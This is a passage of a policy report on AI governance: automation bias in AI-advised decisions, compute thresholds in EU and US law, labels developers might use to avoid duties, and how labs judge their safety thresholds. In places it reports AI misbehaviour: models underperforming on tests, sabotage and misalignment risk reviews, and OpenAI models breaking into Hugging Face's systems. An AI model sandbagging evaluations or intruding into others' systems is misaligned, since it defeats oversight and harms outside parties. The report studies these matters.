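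One reason may be that the AI copied the doctors. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later check of 58 cases from the trial. When the AI went second, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, despite instructions to reason independently, compared with 3% when it went first. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. The obvious remedy is to record the doctor's judgement without showing it to the AI.

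Other researchers have added advice or taken it away. In the three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), always showing a second opinion beside the AI's made people follow the AI less when it was wrong, but also when it was right. The effect was the same whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. Letting people ask for a second opinion sometimes avoided the drop in how often they followed the AI when it was right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested hiding some of an AI's predictions from hospital clinicians. This reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall but led the clinicians to miss more cases of disease.

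### Explanations, sources and confidence

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if checking it is easier than doing the task again. This idea comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), and Bo and colleagues use it to explain why people ignored advice they had to work out for themselves. A caseworker can check "the applicant is under 18" against a date of birth in seconds. Checking a page of reasoning about an applicant's reliability may take longer than reading the file.

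Language models write fluent explanations for wrong answers too. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Sources worked better, increasing reliance on right answers and reducing it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which suggests they were reading it. But sources help only if they are relevant and people read them properly. Some of the dermatologists gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

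Showing how confident the AI is can also help. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), confidence levels helped people follow the system when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, while detailed reasoning helped little. A more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with serious errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light confidence signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

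That is a useful gain from something easy to add. But the doctors may have been following the traffic light instead of examining the advice more closely. If so, it was the other models that detected the errors, and the method would fail whenever all the models make the same mistake.

### Responsibility and training

An advisory label usually implies that the user is responsible for the decision. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether telling doctors they are responsible makes them more accurate. In the study, 96 doctors each diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their answers.

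| What the doctors read about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific (control group) | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference, though with 24 doctors in each group the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 10. The drop under shared responsibility could be due to chance. The gain from reminders was significant, but those doctors also agreed with the AI more and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so they may have done better by accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice.

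There is less evidence about training. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the doctors' course helped. IIHS describes a study of a Mercedes dashboard in which a short orientation helped people notice when the automatic steering was inactive, though they often still couldn't explain why it was. Most participants, trained or not, also struggled to understand what was happening when the car hadn't yet detected a vehicle ahead.

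### When does advisory use lower risk?

An advisory arrangement makes a system safer only if reviewers can disagree with the system, actually do so, and improve decisions as a result.

Companies mostly assume that reviewers can disagree with the system. Disagreeing takes time, information and authority, which vary between workplaces using the same product under the same label. Allegheny County's call workers had the information and authority they needed. Cigna's doctors didn't take the time, if the reported speed of their reviews is right.

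There is good evidence that people with these advantages sometimes use them, as the call workers and many participants in the experiments above did. How often they do depends on the task and on what the screen shows. Changes such as confidence ratings and well-timed reminders produced the best results. None of the experiments shows that the word "advisory" would have a similar effect.

The most uncertain question is whether disagreement improves decisions. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes bail judges who could overrule an algorithm and had information it lacked, such as details of the current charges and signs of mental illness. They often overruled it, detaining 12% of the low-risk defendants it would have released and releasing 54% of the high-risk defendants it would have detained. Yet 90% of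 the judges did worse than the algorithm. Some may have had aims that the comparison leaves out, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reviewer who is free to disagree will usually make a system safer.

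## How do laws on frontier models set thresholds, and how can a developer stay below them?

The laws in the earlier sections suit a product with one main job, such as ranking applicants or predicting the length of a hospital stay. A large language model can do thousands of jobs, and nobody can list them all before its release. Laws on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, therefore base their thresholds mainly on the amount of computation used in training, and some also use the developer's revenue.

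### Estimating training compute

These laws count operations, which are single additions or multiplications inside a computer chip. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for large language models of the standard kind:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the words or fragments of words the model learns from). The 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

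Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training would take 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 9 × 10^24, which is 10% below the EU's main threshold of 10^25. With 16.7 trillion tokens, the same model would reach the threshold.

The company can also estimate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The training would take about 21 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

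Each method can be used to check the other. Suppose a regulator learns that the company used its 10,000 chips for 30 days. If the chips ran at half their top speed, the total is 1.28 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. At 35% of top speed, it is only 9 × 10^24. The company knows which figure is right, but the regulator would have to ask for its records. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, discusses comparing the two estimates as one way to verify a declaration. It also discusses protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

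The European Commission accepts any method for estimating training compute that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25. Providers must document their assumptions, but one close to the threshold can choose defensible assumptions that keep its estimate below it.

### What counts towards the total

The EU's systemic-risk threshold applies to cumulative compute, which covers every stage that improves the model before release. The Commission's guidelines give examples of what to include.

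| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Testing the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including any the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into the new one | Training a "parent" model from which the new one learns by distillation |

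The rules on synthetic data, meaning text that another model writes for training, give developers a way to stay below the threshold. Suppose that a 400-billion-parameter model wrote 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Writing them took about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25. If the company publishes those tokens, it need not count the operations used to write them, and the total falls back to 9 × 10^24, though the model is just as capable. The Commission allows this because nobody can easily tell public synthetic text from other public text.

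Distillation offers a larger reduction in a model's training compute. A company might use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large parent model and then train a smaller student to imitate it. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold, although much of the student's ability comes from the parent.

A company may not be able to stay below a threshold by distilling a student from its own parent model. The European Commission's guidelines treat whatever a provider develops after its large initial training run as the same model, and mention distillation as one reason for this broad reading. A student could therefore be classified the same way as its parent, although this isn't explicit in the guidelines. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a student distilled from another company's model.

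### The EU presumption

The EU sets two thresholds for AI models, based on the number of operations used to train them. A model trained with more than 10^23 operations is probably "general-purpose" if it generates language, or makes images or video from text. Its provider must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

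These duties under the Act have applied since August 2025. According to National Law Review, the 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules but left these duties on their original timetable. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or 15 million euros.

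A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the upper threshold. Companies plan their computing long in advance, so the notice will often be due before training starts. The provider may argue in the notice that the model doesn't belong in the class, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

The provider can argue most directly that its model doesn't match the most advanced models, using benchmark results or forecasts as support. It may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk for other reasons. But it can't rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission regards a model with strong safeguards as still posing the risk. A provider that has trained its model to refuse every question about weapons must still accept the systemic-risk label and present the refusals as part of its compliance.

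The comparison with the most advanced models also changes as those models improve. A model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train might have been among the best in 2024 and be ordinary by late 2026. Its provider could then honestly argue that it no longer belongs in the class, and this argument gets easier to make each year.

A model under 10^25 can still face the duties, because the Commission can designate it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. But the provider of a surprisingly capable model at 9 × 10^24 has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission or its scientific panel would have to notice the model first. The extra duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

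### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish some information and report serious incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing a full safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than 500 million dollars in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act uses broadly the same figures and is due to take effect in January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes to bring it closer to California's law.

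The company with the 9 × 10^24 model could use eleven times as much compute before reaching the American threshold. Even above that threshold, it might avoid the heavier duties if its revenue were low, because lawmakers chose to spare companies with low sales. A new laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells much, so it could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations while its revenue was 100 million dollars. It could then avoid the heavier duties without relabelling anything. But revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford compliance than of whether its model is dangerous.

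| Rule | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 operations and suitable outputs (indicative) | In force |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 operations (presumption), or designation | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus 500 million dollars in revenue for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | Due in January 2027 |
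| US executive order of June 2026 | Unpublished | In use |

*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the federal executive order, by contrast, rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The order led to a framework for government access to advanced models before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes it as licensing in practice. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has seen it.

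Keeping a threshold secret makes it hard for developers to design models to stay below it. But a developer can still try to persuade officials privately that its model falls outside the framework, and competitors and the public cannot check the argument.

Congress is considering three bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most, by requiring approval first, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would set duties by the developer's size and focus on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for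 advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Developers have more to gain from influencing the definition of "advanced" when a bill demands more of advanced models.

### Is compute still a good proxy?

Erben and colleagues argue for compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training, when nobody can yet test it. Outsiders can potentially verify the amount, for instance through companies that rent out chips. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold affects only developers with a lot of money. Tests of dangerous abilities lack most of these advantages, though they may be closer to what lawmakers care about.

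The same study acknowledges that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. One reason is that newer models do much more computation when they answer. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take a hundred times as many. The longer reasoning may solve a problem that the short answer gets wrong, but its operations don't count as training compute.

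Better designs also get more ability from the same amount of training. For example, many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token needs only about 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, fewer than the 100-billion-parameter model above.

A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Among the eight small models that the European Commission used to set its lower threshold, one with 3.8 billion parameters took less than 10^23 operations to train, while another with 600 million parameters took more because its developer used eleven times as much text.

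Compute can be worth using to decide which models a regulator should examine first, even if it is an imperfect proxy. Critics think the problems above make it a poor basis for regulation. Yew and colleagues cite work that calls it a gameable proxy, and the European Commission itself calls it "imperfect". Relying on compute does more harm if regulators treat a model below the threshold as safe, since distillation and longer reasoning both produce capable models there.

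The EU's threshold also needs updating. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold despite requests from experts and governments. No new figure seems to have appeared by early December.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising the threshold if tens of models exceed it. But suppose the purpose is to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon, and the compute needed for this ability halves every year. A model that needed 10^25 operations in 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, so the threshold would have to fall by a factor of eight. A developer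 that wants to avoid the legal duties can argue for a higher threshold by citing only the first purpose.

The Commission could cover the gap by actively using its power to designate models. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. That order seems unfortunate, because no single compute threshold will catch both the largest models and the small ones trained on their outputs.

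### "General-purpose" and "narrow"

A provider can try to replace the high-risk duties with lighter ones by presenting a product for a listed use as a general-purpose model. Yew and colleagues give an example from education, in which a company that sells a tutoring and grading system would face the high-risk rules. If the company instead markets a general-purpose model that is also good at teaching, it could reach the same schools but would face at most the systemic-risk rules, which they consider less demanding.

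This works best for a company that supplies only the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that builds its own model into its own system must meet the rules for both. Under the Commission's later draft on high-risk systems, failing to exclude high-risk uses also counts against the provider. For a general-purpose assistant that really isn't meant for any listed use, the model rules may matter more than the system rules because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, most AI agents are not necessarily high-risk.

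A developer can also try to avoid the rules for general-purpose models by labelling a model "narrow". The European Commission accepts that a model which can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations. A company might therefore sell a broad language model as a "contract-drafting model", but this should fail because the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Marketing has much more effect on whether a system is classed as high-risk, because that depends largely on the provider's stated purpose.

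### "Open source"

Open-source models get a partial exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, so calling a model open source doesn't remove these duties above 10^25 FLOP.

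Yew and colleagues objected in June 2025 that the Act didn't define a free and open-source licence, which invited "open-washing", or claiming the benefits of openness while withholding much of what makes a model open. The Commission addressed most of this objection in guidelines a month later. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research use, forbids redistribution or requires a separate agreement once the model has a certain number of users. The provider also cannot make the model available only through its own paid or advertising-funded website.

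A provider can still release a model that is so expensive to run that few others can use it, or leave out the safety filters that a business would need. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. A company might describe a restriction on competitors as a safety measure, although the Commission could use the wording to object.

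### "Research only" and "internal"

The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer could therefore keep its strongest model in-house, call it a research model and release only weaker ones.

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that unreleased models may still fall under the Act. The paper was written after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, which shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders.

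The Commission's guidelines partly support this. They treat a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that runs a company's customer accounts would plainly be covered. One that helps engineers write the code for a product is harder to classify, because the company could say that its engineers would manage without it. That argument becomes less convincing as the engineers hand over more of their work to the model, but the company could still dispute what counts as "essential".

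Research can also move into products without anyone deciding that it should. Yew and colleagues describe how research datasets end up in commercial use, sometimes deliberately, and suggest that firms could choose to ignore this. A research-only licence has a drawback for the provider, however, because it rules out the open-source exemption. A company that releases a model publicly therefore has to choose between the two labels.

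### "Minor update"

A developer that improves a model may prefer to call the result an update rather than a new model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, under the EU guidelines, a provider's own later work on a model never creates a new one, however large the change.

Compute used for later improvements counts toward the total, so this is less generous than it looks. If the company with the 9 × 10^24 model uses another 1.5 × 10^24 operations to improve it, the total passes 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission, whether it calls the release version 2.0 or 1.0.1.

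Calling a release an update is more useful to a developer when the original model is older. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the European Commission applies this deadline to such a model throughout its life. A developer could therefore present a much stronger 2026 release as an update to a 2025 model and claim the later date. The legal test is whether the developer did a new large initial training run, which outsiders usually can't see. Erben and colleagues found that frequent updates, especially OpenAI's, make it hard to tell new models from modified ones.

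Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 9 × 10^24 model, that threshold is 3 × 10^24 operations, or training on another 5 trillion tokens. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10^23 operations, 90 times lower, so the company has a strong reason to ask for the figure.

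A third of the original compute is a very high threshold for dangerous modifications. A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and three unrelated companies could each add 30% in turn without any of them reaching the threshold. The Commission calls the figure indicative, and its underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, so it could still act against a small but harmful one.

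A developer outside the EU can also label its model "not for the EU market". If the developer clearly excludes distribution and use there, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway becomes the model's provider. That company may then have to give the authorities documentation about training it had no part in.

### What have developers actually done?

Developers update their models constantly, and at least one internal research model has been involved in a serious incident, but neither fact shows that anyone chose the label to avoid a law. Predictions that developers might stay below 10^25 by publishing synthetic data, distilling another company's model or favouring convenient assumptions are based only on the wording of the rules. There seems to be no documented case of a developer stopping a training run early to stay under a legal threshold.

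Companies in other industries have designed products to fit a less regulated class. Yew and colleagues cite Chrysler, which designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. It is plausible that AI developers would similarly limit training compute to stay below a threshold, but the leading companies have a strong reason not to, because they may fall behind competitors just to avoid some paperwork. The temptation is probably greater for developers behind the leaders, whose models would be near the threshold anyway.

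The lack of cases is weak evidence because developers publish so little. Erben and colleagues found that, among companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

Economists detect some kinds of tax avoidance by looking for taxpayers who cluster just below a threshold. The Commission could look for the same clustering among models, since providers must record the computing resources they used and hand over the record on request. But open-source providers below 10^25 FLOP don't have to keep that record, so the Commission would miss models labelled both open-source and below the threshold.

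## Who decides whether a model has crossed a laboratory's own safety threshold?

A compute threshold does not directly measure what a model can do. Many developers also set their own capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous abilities to safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

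The company first describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then evaluates its models for that ability with automated tests, trials with volunteers or expert opinion. Someone at the company judges from the results whether a model has the ability. If it does, the company applies safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model.

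Judging whether test results cross the threshold leaves the most room for a favourable label. Suppose volunteers complete 35% of a harmless practice task without a model and 50% with it. If the framework sets the threshold at "significant" help, someone still has to judge whether 15 percentage points is significant. Models can also underperform on tests, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability.

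### The wording at three companies

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The OpenAI column lists the areas of risk that the company tracks. In each area, OpenAI rates a model's capability as High or Critical once it is serious enough.

| Area | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
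|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Can "reduce barriers to creating and using biological or chemical weapons" |
| Cybersecurity | No threshold | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | Can create "new risks of scaled cyberattacks and vulnerability exploitation" |
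| AI research | Could "fully substitute" for all the company's research scientists and engineers, or brings "dramatic acceleration" | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" improving AI at Google, or has made progress accelerate "substantially" | Can improve AI in ways that make it harder for people to control |

Anthropic also has a higher biology threshold, for models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. Google has a lower one, for models that can help with attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

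Most of these thresholds depend on words of degree, such as "significantly" and "sufficient". Anthropic gave up fixed tests in October 2024, arguing that they could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold. The argument is fair, because a two-year-old test may reveal little about a model released today. But outsiders can't check a judgment about "significantly" the way they can check whether a model passed a fixed test.

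Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so no result on a hacking test could put a model over one. The company still tests its models' hacking skills, and it gave Claude Fable 5 classifiers, which are filters that detect when the model is used for hacking.

A laboratory may still release a model that has crossed a threshold. According to The Decoder, OpenAI must secure a model rated High before deploying it. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The current version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says it is better for the company to be honest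 about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### An intern, an assistant or a researcher

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published that November, it estimated that its agents had completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

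The job title "intern" describes who assigns and checks the work more than how much of it the system can do. An agent with a 46% success rate would get three such tasks in a row right only about one time in ten, if the tasks were independent, so a person has to check its work. If the rate rose to 95%, the agents would be doing most of the work that staff handed them, but OpenAI could still call them interns and keep checking their work.

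The title "intern" already doesn't match the spending. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Few companies would spend anything like that on an intern, although list prices probably overstate what the computing costs OpenAI.

When a threshold requires full automation, a developer can benefit from calling its system an assistant. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold only if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, so a model that still needed people for a few tasks would fall below it. Google's threshold uses the phrase "any team of researchers", which could mean at least one team or every team. A model that could do all the work of one small team would cross the threshold only under the first reading.

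Anthropic and Google also have thresholds based on the speed of AI progress, and an AI assistant can cross them. If researchers with AI assistants improve models twice as fast as before, human approval of each experiment doesn't keep the model below the threshold. However, Google's threshold applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate development, so the company can confirm the crossing only after the acceleration has begun.

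### What it takes to double progress

Anthropic counts AI progress as "dramatic acceleration" if it is twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate the company saw before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and methods become three times as efficient at using it, a ninefold gain overall. Anthropic explains that doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year.

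The researchers have to speed up even more than that because they also need computing power to test their ideas, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, though people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

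Clarifying a threshold's wording can change the threshold substantially. Anthropic's February 2026 wording could be read to mean that AI had doubled either overall progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant overall progress. On Cotra's figures, AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast to meet that threshold, but only twice as fast to meet the one based on productivity.

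METR studied the speed-up at Anthropic in autumn 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. On a ratio scale, 2 is almost exactly in the middle of that range, so the true figure is about as likely to be above 2 as below it. Anthropic's policy uses a somewhat different baseline, the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

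People who know this evidence describe it differently. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that these models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

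Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

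Under Anthropic's policy, the company must obtain a full external review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded is over the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's leaders and governing bodies also decide whether a report counts as heavily redacted. The company can therefore avoid this requirement by judging that no model is over the threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive access anyway, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, can demand a review at any time.

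### Which models get a full assessment?

Google assesses a new frontier model against its thresholds before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if the model has clearly improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had crossed a threshold.

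That exemption covers small, private releases, so calling a model "experimental" or a "preview" doesn't by itself qualify it. A model that anybody can sign up to use needs the assessment, whatever it is called. But Google's framework sets no deadline for publishing the results. A company with similar rules could test an "experimental" model properly, release it to millions of people and publish the documentation weeks later without breaking its framework.

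"Not a frontier model" is a more useful label for a developer. Google defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities are close to or above those of its other models, so the standard rises as its best model improves. Suppose a dangerous ability begins at 60 on some scale. When Google's best model scores 62, a cheaper model that scores 55 is near the frontier, so Google tests it. Two years later, the best model scores 95 and the cheaper one 65. The cheaper model is now above 60, but Google could say it is no longer near the frontier. Google may run a lighter check on such models to see whether they need a full assessment, which would catch this case if Google ran the check consistently.

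Anthropic often classifies a model by comparing it with a stronger one. It said it placed Claude Sonnet 5 below the automated-research threshold because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic likewise concluded that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. These comparisons save work and are usually sound, but if Anthropic has misjudged the stronger model, it may misjudge the weaker one too.

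OpenAI used a similar shortcut for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biological research that it trained from GPT-5.5. OpenAI rated the model High for biology. It considered the model comparable to GPT-5.5 in other areas, so it left those results out of the card, and readers cannot use the card to check the comparison.

A developer could also try to avoid a new assessment by releasing many small updates. If each of three updates makes a model 10% better, no single update looks large, but together they make it 33% better (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1). Google and Anthropic have largely prevented this. Google compares a new version with the last one it fully assessed, and Anthropic compares a new public model with those for which it has already published a risk analysis.

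Models that a company uses only internally are harder for outsiders to track. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an internal model it called only "Model 2". The company's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, which may be some time after its staff begin using the model.

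### Who reads unclear results?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the trust, which must approve the report only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name.

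A chief executive who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold also wants to sell the model. Anthropic offers some protection against this conflict of interest by showing the full risk report to at least 200 employees and letting staff report breaches anonymously. Those employees can object but can't overrule the decision.

Whether a model counts as over the threshold can depend on what the company does when it isn't sure. Suppose its experts think there is a 30% chance that a model can give novices real help with a weapon. The model is over the threshold if the company's rule is to apply safeguards unless it can rule the ability out, but under it if the rule is to apply them only when the ability is more likely than not.

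Anthropic has responded in different ways when unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company couldn't rule out that the model would help with weapons, so it applied its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating research, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed it, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". By then, models had passed most of its autonomy tests, and the company had been relying partly on a survey of its own staff.

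As a precaution, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Crossing the threshold would have required something similar. The company therefore acted more cautiously than the label required, but people who read only the label wouldn't know that.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's judgements several times. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the company's February 2026 claim that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) also published an updated version of the review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

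Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals of their own. Their best guess, published by METR in October, was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

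This agreement gives little reassurance about later models, because limited abilities stop being a protection as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

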